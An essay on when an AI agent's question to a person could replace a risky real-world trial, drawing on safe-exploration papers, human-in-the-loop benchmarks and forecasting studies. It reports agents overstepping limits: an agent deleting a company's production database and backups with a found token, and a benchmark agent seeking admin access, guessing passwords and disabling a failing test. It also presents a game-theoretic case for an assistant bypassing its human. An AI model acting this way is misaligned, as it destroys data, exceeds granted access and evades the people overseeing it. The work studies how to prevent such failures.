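# When Asking a Person Would Have Answered an AI Agent's Question Before It Acted

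## What would it mean for a question to a person to replace a trial?

An AI agent is an AI system, now usually built on a large language model, that can use tools to run code, move files, send messages or place orders. It often lacks information its task depends on, such as what a command will do on a particular machine, whether anybody still needs a file, or which of two readings of a request the user meant. Sometimes it can look the answer up. Otherwise it can guess, ask a person, or try something and see what happens.

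Asking a person is attractive when a failed trial would do lasting damage. But the person may be unavailable, misread the question, or answer confidently about a system they last looked at a year ago. Whether a question could have replaced a trial on the real system therefore depends a good deal on who would have had to answer it.

A *trial* is an action that an agent takes in the real world at least partly to find out what the action does. A *query* is a question that the agent asks a person before acting, and the *respondent* is the person it asks or would have asked.

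### Why agents try things

Learning systems ordinarily improve by trying things out. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the agent chooses at every step between exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best) and exploration (taking one whose value is uncertain). An agent that never explores can keep repeating a mediocre action. The simplest method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is ε-greedy selection, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise.

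Agents built on language models explore less mechanically. Under the labelling guide in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an action is exploratory if it is a reasonable probe that changes what the agent knows. A failed command qualifies if it reveals a missing tool or a wrong path and the agent adapts, but repeating the same failure does not. Much of this exploration is harmless. Listing a directory's contents, for example, is exploratory but isn't a trial, because the command's effect is known in advance. It would be a trial if the agent renamed the directory to see which programs fail.

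Exploration can help these agents, at least in simulation, where a wrong move wastes only a few steps. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore text-based rooms before giving them a task, and prompted them to try actions and observe the results instead of assuming them. One agent tried to pick up a laptop while holding a book, failed, and learned that it could carry only one object. In a household test, exploring first modestly raised the success rate of the best-trained small model, from 90.5% to 92.7%. A model trained only on tasks did not benefit (84.6% without exploration, 84.3% with it).

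A trial can do much more harm outside the simulator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) explains why ordinary learning methods do badly in such cases. They assume that later gains will make up for early mistakes, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more carefully afterwards.

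*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that trial-and-error algorithms work only if catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, is impossible. Standard models rule it out by assuming that actions have no lasting effects, that every effect is reversible, or that the world resets at the start of each episode. Without such an assumption, small risks accumulate. If each trial carries an independent 1% chance of irreparable harm, an agent that runs a hundred trials has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it. The paper concludes that an agent that can learn only by acting is in a hopeless position, because it cannot tell an untried action that leads to disaster from one that leads somewhere good. The proposed solution is a *mentor*, the term in learning theory for a person whom the agent can ask for the right action in its current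 state.

### The warning of 2016

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed six general approaches to safer exploration, including practising in simulation and staying inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. The last was to check potentially unsafe actions with a human. They noted that the agent might need to take too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or take them too fast for a person to judge. The agent would also have to tell risky actions from those it could safely take alone, and it would need a safe *holding action* while it waited, such as stopping or doing unrelated work.

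The same paper describes a cleaning robot that should throw out candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The robot could ask the people in the office whether they had lost anything, though perhaps not often. Google Research's plain-language summary, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, explained that asking too often "would be annoying". A year later, *Trial without Error* (2017) tested a human intervention scheme on agents learning Atari games and reported serious problems with scaling it.

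That work concerned reinforcement learners that take enormous numbers of actions. A present-day office or coding agent may take only a few dozen steps on a task, so the difficulty of consulting a person about each one is smaller, but it remains. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests this is partly because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions in the study appeared to be irreversible, and an agent that could reliably identify those would have far fewer questions to ask. It is far from clear that an agent could do so, because Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, and a call that looks reversible by itself can still be a step towards something that isn't.

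### Four conditions

Suppose a small design firm sets an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds a large folder from an old campaign that nobody has opened for months, and it cannot tell whether the folder is still in use. It could run a trial: delete the folder and see whether anything breaks. Or it could put a query to the office manager. For her answer to do the work of the trial, four things have to hold:

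1. She knows the answer.
2. She can reply before the *deadline*, the last moment at which an answer could still change what the agent does.
3. She understands the question as the agent means it.
4. She answers correctly.

Any of these can fail even when the others hold. Suppose a contractor once set up a script that reads the folder every quarter. If the office manager has never heard of the script, she may honestly reply within a minute that she doesn't know. If she knows about it but is on a flight until evening, and the drive will be full at four, her answer will come too late. She may be at her desk and know about the script, but take "in use" to mean that colleagues open the files, and truthfully answer no to that question. Or she may understand the question but confuse this folder with the one from the year before, and answer no about the wrong campaign.

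The agent can detect only some of these mishaps. The unanswered message and the "I don't know" are *visible failures*, because the agent can tell that it has no answer and can fall back on a holding action or ask somebody else. The misreading and the mix-up are *silent failures*, in which the agent takes a wrong answer as right and deletes the folder with more confidence than it had before it asked. Ignorance can cause either kind of failure, depending on whether the office manager admits it or says "no, that's dead" because she has never seen anyone use the folder.

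*Availability* is the probability that the respondent replies within the time allowed, and *accuracy* is the probability that a reply is correct. A reviewer can combine the two to estimate whether asking would have worked.

Researchers encountered most of these conditions well before there were language-model agents. In active learning, a program picks the examples from which it would learn most and asks an "oracle", usually a person, to label them. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) objected in *Proactive learning* that the standard theory assumed a single oracle that was never wrong, always answered, and had costs that did not matter. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* later treated the same problem with oracles that are "reluctant" and "fallible". A reluctant oracle fails visibly by not answering, while a fallible one fails silently by answering wrongly. Misunderstood questions hardly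 arise in that setting because the question is always "which label?", but an agent that writes its own questions can be misunderstood.

### Four things an agent may need

The agent with the folder might lack any of several things, and a person is not equally good at supplying them all.

An agent about to delete a folder may need a *local fact*, such as which programs have read the folder this year. It may need to know a *person's wish*, such as whether the firm wants to keep its old drafts. It may need a *prediction* of what the deletion will do, such as whether it will make the quarterly report fail. Or it may need *permission* to delete the folder. The first three call for *information questions*. In a *permission question*, the agent asks whether it may take an action it already understands. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) builds this distinction into a test of when agents should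 ask.

Needing a local fact is often the weakest reason to ask a person. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of steps it was in the world, where the agent could check records, rules or the state of the system. The user had it in the other 10.9%. One of their agents asked a customer for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another looked everything up but never asked what the customer meant by a "later" flight, and booked the wrong one.

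Their method distinguishes wishes from facts by splitting the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The system guesses several readings of the user's goal and estimates how probable each next action is under each reading. It then divides its total uncertainty, H, so that H = AU + EU. AU measures how far the readings disagree about what to do, and EU is the average uncertainty that remains once a reading is fixed. If AU is high, the agent asks the user, because the right action depends on what the user wants. If AU is low and EU is high, it checks the world with read-only tools, which change nothing and so are not trials. The proportions come from simulated shops and airlines with well-kept databases, and a real office has more facts that nobody has recorded. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is built on such facts, which only a human operator knows, and a question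 about one is worth asking to the extent that the answer could change the best decision.

A trial most directly provides a prediction, and agents may seldom ask people for one. Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work. The common reasons were to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to request credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). None of these is plainly a request for a prediction, though offering a choice of approaches may involve one. Many of the questions agents ask today therefore replace a guess about what the user wants, rather than a trial.

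A person who cannot predict what an action would do may still make the trial unnecessary by suggesting a safe action. The method in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) requires a mentor who knows one safe action, but the mentor need not recognise every dangerous one. The office manager may not know what deleting the folder would break but still know that copying it to the spare disk first is harmless.

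Questions about permission are different because a refusal fully answers them. If the agent asks whether it may delete the folder and the office manager says no, no experiment could overturn that answer. A trial couldn't have answered the question either, because a successful deletion would show only that the agent had access, not that it had permission. If the manager doesn't reply, the agent still doesn't have permission.

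An unanswered information question is not by itself a reason to run a trial, because the agent can usually leave the folder alone. In Plaut's formal model, the agent can abstain at any step for a reward of zero, while acting can gain at most 1 and has no limit on what it can lose. But an agent that abstains may miss actions worth taking, and Plaut proves that when every situation is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to discover which actions those are. The agent is under pressure to act without an answer only when waiting itself does harm. For some of those cases, people can prepare a *standing instruction*, an answer given in advance for a type of situation ("archive anything untouched for a year, delete nothing").

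### The query that nobody made

When an agent has asked a question, a reviewer can read it and the reply, but often the agent didn't ask. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave, lists several things an agent may do about a missing fact: ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead on a stated assumption, go ahead on an unstated one, or leave out the part that depended on the fact. Only an agent that asks and waits gives the respondent a chance to prevent anything. In the other cases, the reviewer has to imagine the agent asking first and consider how the exchange would have gone.

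Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether asking a person would have answered the agent's question. Once the quarterly report has failed, everybody at the design firm knows that the folder was in use, including people who would have been sure the day before that it wasn't. A fair judgment has to use only what was knowable at the time: what the agent had seen that should have raised the question, whom it could have reached, and what that person would have said then.

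An incident at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, shows how much depends on which question one imagines the agent asking. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent hit an obstacle during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent then deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single call to the hosting provider. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* adds that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and used an access token it had found, and that the company eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account. It is hard to tell from outside whether the deletion was a trial or the agent was simply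 certain and mistaken.

The deletion took nine seconds, and nothing about a routine staging task obviously prevented the agent from waiting for a reply. If it had asked "may I delete this storage volume?" and said which one, somebody at PocketOS could quite possibly have stopped it. The question "can this token touch anything outside staging?" looks less likely to have helped, because the company had not realised that the token allowed that kind of access, according to The Verge. An honest and prompt reply might well have been a mistaken "no".

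## Does anyone know the answer?

The people at PocketOS could have said immediately whether they wanted their live data deleted, but they were wrong about what the access token could reach. People tend to know what they want, but they are less reliable about the systems they use and often unreliable about what a change will do. It is unclear how far this holds for the questions agents ask, because most tests of AI agents replace the person with a program that already has the answer.

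### What a missing answer is worth

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much an answer helps. It tests whether coding agents ask for help when their instructions have gaps. The benchmark started from 300 tasks that leading models could already solve, half of which involve changing real software projects and half writing a database query in SQL. Human annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing values, as when a task asks for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that then names southern ones.

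The agent can question a simulated respondent through a tool called ask_human. A language model compares each question with a registry of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". The answer must exist nowhere else, so that the agent cannot find it by searching or by a lucky guess.

Each task also had to pass two checks, which together ensure that its difficulty comes almost entirely from the missing answers. The necessity check required that the reference models solve the task at most 5% of the time without the tool. The sufficiency check required at least one model's success rate to approach 90% when every answer was supplied in advance. The benchmark's public page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, puts this second threshold at 85%.

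Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Model | SQL, all answers given | SQL, agent must decide to ask | Software, all answers given | Software, agent must decide to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
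| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks when given all the answers, and at most about 5% when given none. Scores in the "must decide" columns are low in large part because the agents never asked some questions and asked others too vaguely. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%.

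Agents have since become much better at asking. Across both kinds of task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% when it had to decide for itself whether to ask. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra 65.32. Scale Labs does not name the measure on the leaderboard, but in June it ranked models by the same best-of-three success rate. If it still does, most of the shortfall has gone.

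As agents get better at asking, more depends on whether the person has the answer. HiL-Bench isn't designed to measure this, because its simulated respondent has every answer in the registry and replies at once. The respondent's main failing is that it sometimes rejects a relevant question (it recognised 91% of them in validation), but the agent can see when this happens. The benchmark therefore measures the value of asking when availability and accuracy are both close to 1.

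A respondent who knew less would be much less help, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. If there are four gaps and the respondent has a 90% chance of knowing each answer, independently of the others, the agent gets all four answers about 66% of the time. At 70%, this falls to 24%. Real people's knowledge is probably less evenly spread, since whoever wrote the specification may know all four answers and a new colleague may know none.

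A knowledgeable person could not have supplied everything at the start, either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an SQL task's description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Until the agent has explored its environment, neither it nor the person may notice that anything is missing.

### What real users leave out

There is some evidence that real users have useful answers they haven't given. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated just the problem, or the problem and a little context such as a link.

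The researchers then took detailed reports from public software projects and varied how much of each report the agent saw. Including the desired behaviour (what the software should do once fixed) raised the success rate on bug fixes by 8 percentage points. For new features, including the reason for wanting the feature raised the success rate by up to 7 points. Only 5% of the real requests contained this kind of information. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the computing environment made no measurable difference, perhaps because the agents could work those out themselves. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that, in customer-service tasks, most of the missing information was in records the agent could check.

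The people who wrote those detailed reports had evidently thought about what they wanted. A developer who types one line about a crash may know just as clearly what he wants and not bother to write it down. Or he may know only that he wants the crash to stop, in which case he will make up an answer on the spot if the agent asks him a question.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code offers more direct evidence that people know things the agent doesn't. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), which users did without waiting to be asked. The study doesn't measure whether what they said was right, and here too Claude classified the reasons.

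Most of the agent's own reasons for stopping, such as vague requests and missing credentials, also concern things a user can supply. When the agent needs diagnostic information or test results, the user may not know the answer, but she can often run the test and report back. This is nearly as good as already knowing, unless it means running the dangerous trial on the agent's behalf.

### Wishes that nobody has formed yet

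Every gap in HiL-Bench has exactly one right answer, because the rules for building the benchmark exclude any gap that doesn't. People's wishes are often less settled. Suppose the design firm's agent asks the office manager whether the firm wants to keep the drafts from the old campaign. She has never thought about it, can't picture needing them, and says no. In the spring, the client asks to revive an idea that existed only in those drafts. The office manager had understood the question and answered honestly, but she had no settled wish to report.

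Economists use the term hypothetical bias for a related gap, between what people say in a survey they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. Many of an agent's questions are also hypothetical, since the respondent has to imagine an outcome and guess how she will feel about it. It is not clear how large the gap is for the small practical choices that agents ask about. I would be surprised if it were large for a question like which date format to use, which most people have settled many times before, but it could be for a question about reorganising ten years of files.

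Anthropic's figures contain only slight evidence of users working out what they want after the agent has started. Users attributed 5% of interruptions to a change of requirements mid-task. Some of them had presumably worked out what they wanted by watching the agent produce something else, while others may have had a new instruction from a client. The figure also excludes users who changed their minds after the agent had finished.

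An agent can make a choice less hypothetical by giving the person something to look at. Two concrete options are easier to judge than an open question, and a mock-up or a list of the first fifty files due for deletion is easier still. Showing someone a mock-up still counts as asking, because it changes nothing that anybody depends on. But people form some preferences only by using the thing. A team may approve a new filing scheme on paper and hate it by the second week. Nobody on the team could know that beforehand, so the most useful question is whether they will try the scheme for two weeks with the old one kept intact.

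### Obstacles that only a person can remove

Sometimes the agent has already identified the problem and needs someone to fix it. Claude Code's requests for credentials or access are often like this. The person who receives such a request must be able to help, but may need to know very little.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench around such situations. They took 102 software repair tasks from ten Python projects and disturbed the agent's working environment in one of twelve ways. Six of the disturbances are lasting barriers that the agent cannot legitimately remove, such as a read-only source folder. The others block only the testing, clear up after a retry, or ask the agent to fix a bug that is already gone. Eight models worked on the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, once with ordinary tools and once with an added tool, escalate_to_human,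 which ends the run and files a request for help. There were 19,371 runs in total.

For each lasting barrier, the researchers specified what an agent would have to see to be able to tell that it needed outside help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that belonged to the administrator account. By the fifth step, the system had blocked its edit, shown it who owned the folder, and blocked its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out.

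Without the added tool, agents facing lasting barriers saw enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs used up the budget, compared with 6.7% with the tool. The share of runs in which an agent made an unsafe request after seeing the evidence, such as guessing a password, also fell from 3.89% to 0.68% with the tool. Guessing a password is a trial that a request to the administrator could have replaced.

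The tool came with instructions to hand over lasting problems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having someone to ask from that of learning that stopping is acceptable. Agents without the tool could already end a run and report their work as unverified, which suggests the explicit invitation mattered.

No person answered any of these requests. In a smaller follow-up with one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a script repaired the environment whenever the agent asked for help. When Chen and colleagues added a monitor that reminded the agent of the evidence it had seen, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. About half of the runs that asked for help therefore ended in a repair, roughly the model's success rate when nothing was broken (50%). Help restored the agent to its normal ability, but the script always provided it, whereas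 a person might refuse or be unavailable.

A human administrator would also have to work from what the agent wrote. GPT-5.6 Terra judged that 74.1% of 3,149 requests gave the recipient enough information to act. Most of the others named the obstacle and the help needed but left out part of what the agent had already changed or tested.

Asking was a mistake when the obstacle would have gone away by itself. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent escalated with an empty patch, and all ten runs failed. The system would have recovered after two failed calls. Trying again would have been harmless and would have given the agent more information than most people could.

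### Predicting what an action will do

Some predictions require only knowledge of a local fact, not skill at forecasting. If the contractor remembers that his script reads the old campaign folder, he can say that deleting the folder will break the quarterly report. Prediction is harder when the outcome depends on how many people will react to something, and even specialists often do badly at it.

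The best evidence comes from researchers who forecast the results of experiments before seeing them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers 53,298 forecasts for all 100 projects posted on a public prediction platform from 2020 to 2024, with results for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect, but forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments on average. Forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate than others, and those who were more confident were less accurate.

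*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists did no better than simple heuristics and models, and often did worse. They too overestimated how well interventions would work. An agent that asks a specialist "will this help?" should therefore expect to hear yes too often. These studies don't show whether people also misjudge the chance that an action will do harm, or in which direction.

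Companies that run online controlled experiments, or A/B tests, have found something similar. They show a website change to some users and the old version to others, then compare the results. According to Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013), less than a third of ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, and the share was even lower at the search engine Bing. Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments* quotes Ron Kohavi, who worked on these experiments at Microsoft, as saying that a third of the ideas helped, a third made no significant difference, and a third did harm.

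Other companies report lower success rates. According to Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), nine out of ten ideas at Booking.com failed to improve the figures, Netflix believed that 90% of its ideas were wrong, and as many as 96.1% of ideas at Google failed to produce a positive result. These numbers come from different years and are probably based on different definitions of success. GrowthBook's *designing ab testing experiments for long term growth* attributes Microsoft's relatively good 33% to its teams refining ideas before testing them.

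A 10% success rate does not mean that people at these companies predict correctly 10% of the time, because teams don't test only the ideas they expect to succeed. A team may test an idea it gives one chance in five because the test takes little effort and the gain could be large. It may also skip the test when it is sure of the result. Still, somebody thought each of these ideas was worth building, and at Microsoft about as many did harm as did good.

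### When a forecast cannot replace the trial

Suppose an agent runs a shop's website and wants to know whether a shorter checkout form would raise sales. Let *p* be the share of such ideas that work, *s* the share of working ideas to which the marketing manager says yes, and *f* the share of failing ideas to which she also says yes. If she says yes to this one, the probability that it works is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

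Suppose a third of ideas work, and she approves 80% of those and 60% of the rest. Her approval then raises the probability that an idea works from 33% to 40%. If she approved good and bad ideas equally often, the probability would stay at 33%, however sure she sounded.

An experiment is much better evidence than the manager's yes. GrowthBook calculates that at a company where a third of ideas work, a statistically significant improvement has a 5.9% chance of being a false alarm, so a positive result raises the agent's confidence that the idea works to about 94%. Where only a tenth of ideas work, the false-alarm rate is 22%, so a positive result raises the agent's confidence from 10% to 78%, while the manager's yes would raise it to only 13%.

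The agent wants to know how several thousand customers will behave when given a form that none of them has seen. The manager can't answer that, because nobody knows yet. The customers couldn't reliably predict it either, for the same reason that the office manager couldn't say whether she would miss the drafts. An agent that forecasts better than the people around it has even less to gain from asking them for a prediction.

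Even when only a trial can answer the agent's question, the agent may be wrong to run it. The manager may not know whether the form will raise sales but still know that only 1% of customers should see it at first, and not in the week before Christmas. A rough forecast is also enough when the possible harm is large. If she thinks there is one chance in twenty that the new form will lose orders already in progress, the agent should use a test copy of the shop without needing a better estimate.

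### Finding the person who knows

HiL-Bench has one respondent who holds every answer, but at the design firm, the contractor knows about the script, the accountant knows who needs the quarterly report, and the office manager knows what the firm has promised its clients. Asking the wrong person may fail visibly or silently.

Suppose twelve people might use the folder and each knows only about their own work. One of them can confirm that the folder is in use, but the agent needs all twelve replies to be sure that it isn't. If each person has an 80% chance of replying in time, the agent will hear from all of them only about 7% of the time. So asking is much better for finding a reason to keep the folder than for confirming that it's safe to delete. Announcing that the folder will be deleted on Friday unless someone objects doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would count a person on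 leave as having no objection.

The agent can narrow down who to ask without disturbing anyone. The folder's access log may show which account last read it, and the script may include its author's name. Checking these changes nothing, and the agent may then need to message only one person instead of twelve.

When instructions contradict each other, it is harder to know whom to ask. In one HiL-Bench example, a requirement gives administrators a special privilege, but guidance from another source contradicts it. The benchmark's registry contains the resolution. In a company, the two documents may have different authors, and each will confirm their own version. The agent then needs someone with the authority to choose between the versions, and that person may have to make a decision that nobody has made yet.

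DellaVigna and Vivalt found that neither expertise in the field nor confidence identified the more accurate forecasters. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, so past record is a better guide to whom to ask for a prediction. The average forecast was also quite predictive, so it can make sense to ask several people and combine their answers. Averaging would be a poor way to settle a local fact, though. If the contractor says his script reads the folder, the doubts of ten colleagues should count for very little.

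Reaching each additional person takes time, and even a correct answer becomes less useful as the deadline approaches. The person who knows may also work for another organization. The hosting provider that issued PocketOS's access token was presumably better able than anyone at PocketOS to say what the token could delete.

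## What if the agent knows more than the person?

An agent that has read a hosting provider's documentation and all the code that uses an access token may know far more about that token than the person it would ask. Asking somebody who knows less is sometimes pointless.

Whether asking would help depends on what the agent knows more about. The agent may know more in general but lack something the person has, such as a preference, a local fact or the authority to decide. It may know more about the specific question. Or neither may know the answer, because no observation so far settles it and only a trial or a simulation could.

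### Knowing more, but not the missing piece

The design firm's office manager knows what the firm promised its client and can decide what the firm keeps, even if the agent understands file systems far better than she does and has counted every file in the old campaign folder.

A small game shows how this kind of split affects the value of asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an AI assistant that can act at once, wait for a person to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the deletion code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code brings both of them the same payoff:

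| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person must decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, approving averages −1, so she blocks. On version 2.0, it averages +2, so she approves. The overall average is +1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants, and knows that she is perfectly rational, can have a reason to bypass her.

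But waiting in this game only asks for permission, without exchanging any information. If the assistant could ask "which version are you running?", it would run only compatible code and the average payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone with no loss. The case for acting alone also depends on failure doing little harm. If running legacy code on version 2.0 lost more than 3 instead of 1, the assistant would do better to discard legacy code than to run it unasked, while asking for the version would still average 2.

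The model assumes that the agent and the person share the same payoff, that the person is rational, that asking her carries no penalty, and that they face a single decision whose rules both know. Real replies take time, which counts against asking. An agent whose aims differ a little from the firm's would be less suited to acting alone. Garber and colleagues also found games in which giving the person more information makes it optimal for the agent to wait less often, so an agent doesn't always have more reason to ask a better-informed person.

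### Predictions on which AI systems match or beat experts

An agent is most likely to know more than the person when the question calls for a prediction, since even specialists often predict the results of experiments badly. An early sign of this came from BrainBench, a test introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each item pairs an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that reports a different result. Neuroscientists picked the version they thought was genuine and rated their confidence and expertise. The researchers also measured each version's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. In an illustration of the method, the genuine abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, so the model would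 choose the genuine one.

The models did better than the experts, and a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did even better. The models were also more likely to be right when their confidence, measured by the gap between the two perplexities, was high.

BrainBench is closer than most tests to what a trial provides, because each item concerns an experiment's result. But choosing between two written results is easier than predicting one from scratch, and a perplexity score comes with no reasons. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. An agent with this sort of knowledge could be right without being able to show a person anything she could check.

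More recent comparisons use real events whose outcomes nobody knew in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets AI bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026 the two groups shared 99 questions, on subjects ranging from elections to space. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with those of the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

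Other comparisons put AI systems level with top human forecasters or slightly ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute concedes the point about the old baseline. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus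 Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

The best AI forecasting systems are therefore about as good as the best people on questions like ForecastBench's, and probably better than almost anyone an office agent could ask. They may not be as good on the agent's own questions, because ForecastBench draws on sources such as economic series, share prices and prediction markets, none of which contains the contractor's script. The winning systems are also usually specialised, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind them.

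### When neither of them knows

An agent deciding whether to act needs a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if it acts, but most tournament questions ask only what will happen. Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they were working on a better measurement. According to the blog's *Open Thread 461*, the forecasting company Cassi has since replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, though it is describing its own product.

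So nobody has yet shown that AI systems are better than people at the predictions that most resemble what a trial would reveal, and people's record on them is poor too. As with the shop's new checkout form, the agent and the person won't find the answer by talking to each other.

A simulation can sometimes answer a question that the person can't. The design firm's agent could delete the campaign folder on a copy of the shared drive and run the quarterly report there. This works only if the copy includes whatever the deletion would break. If the contractor's script runs on his own machine, the simulated deletion will look harmless. The person may know that the contractor's machine is missing from the copy, so she can help even if she can't predict what the deletion would do.

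### The circular answer

The person asked may also know only what the agent has just told her. Suppose the office manager is on leave and her temporary replacement has never seen the folder. The agent looks at the dates on the files and writes, "This folder is from an old campaign and nobody has opened it for months. I'm 90% sure it's unused. Shall I delete it?" The replacement finds this reasonable and says yes.

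The manager would have said yes whether or not the contractor's script was reading the folder, because the message would have been the same in both cases. So the agent learns nothing about the folder from her reply, and the chance that it is still in use remains one in ten. A log that records "agent 90% confident, manager confirmed" makes it easy to mistake her reply for independent evidence. If she had been an independent source who was right 90% of the time, the odds that the folder was unused would have risen from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and the chance of a mistake would have fallen to about one in 82.

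The person's yes may still count as permission if she has the authority to give it, but treating it as an answer to a request for information is a mistake.

This matches a theorem in Garber and colleagues. They call a person's observations redundant if those observations add no information about the true state of affairs beyond what the AI has observed. In that case, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never waits for her. If the AI's observations are redundant instead, there is one in which it always waits. But the theorem is about optimal play, so it assumes that the AI draws the right conclusions from what it has seen, and a real agent may not. The replacement could look at the same dates and ask whether "opened" includes programs or only people, which would reveal a gap in the agent's reasoning without adding any new facts.

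Agreement between a person and an agent can also be circular when the agent's view came from people. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen. Suppose an agent presents such a forecast to a manager who has been watching the same market, and she agrees with it. All the information may have come from the traders, even though the agent, the manager and the market look like three sources.

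The respondent is less likely to repeat the agent's conclusion back to it if the agent shows her the material instead. A list of file names might remind even a temporary replacement of something she heard in a meeting. The agent can also ask for her view before giving its own. Similarly, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgments, used forecasts from 111 people who had access to background data and news articles but not to any model's predictions.

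### How far the agent's wording could move the reply

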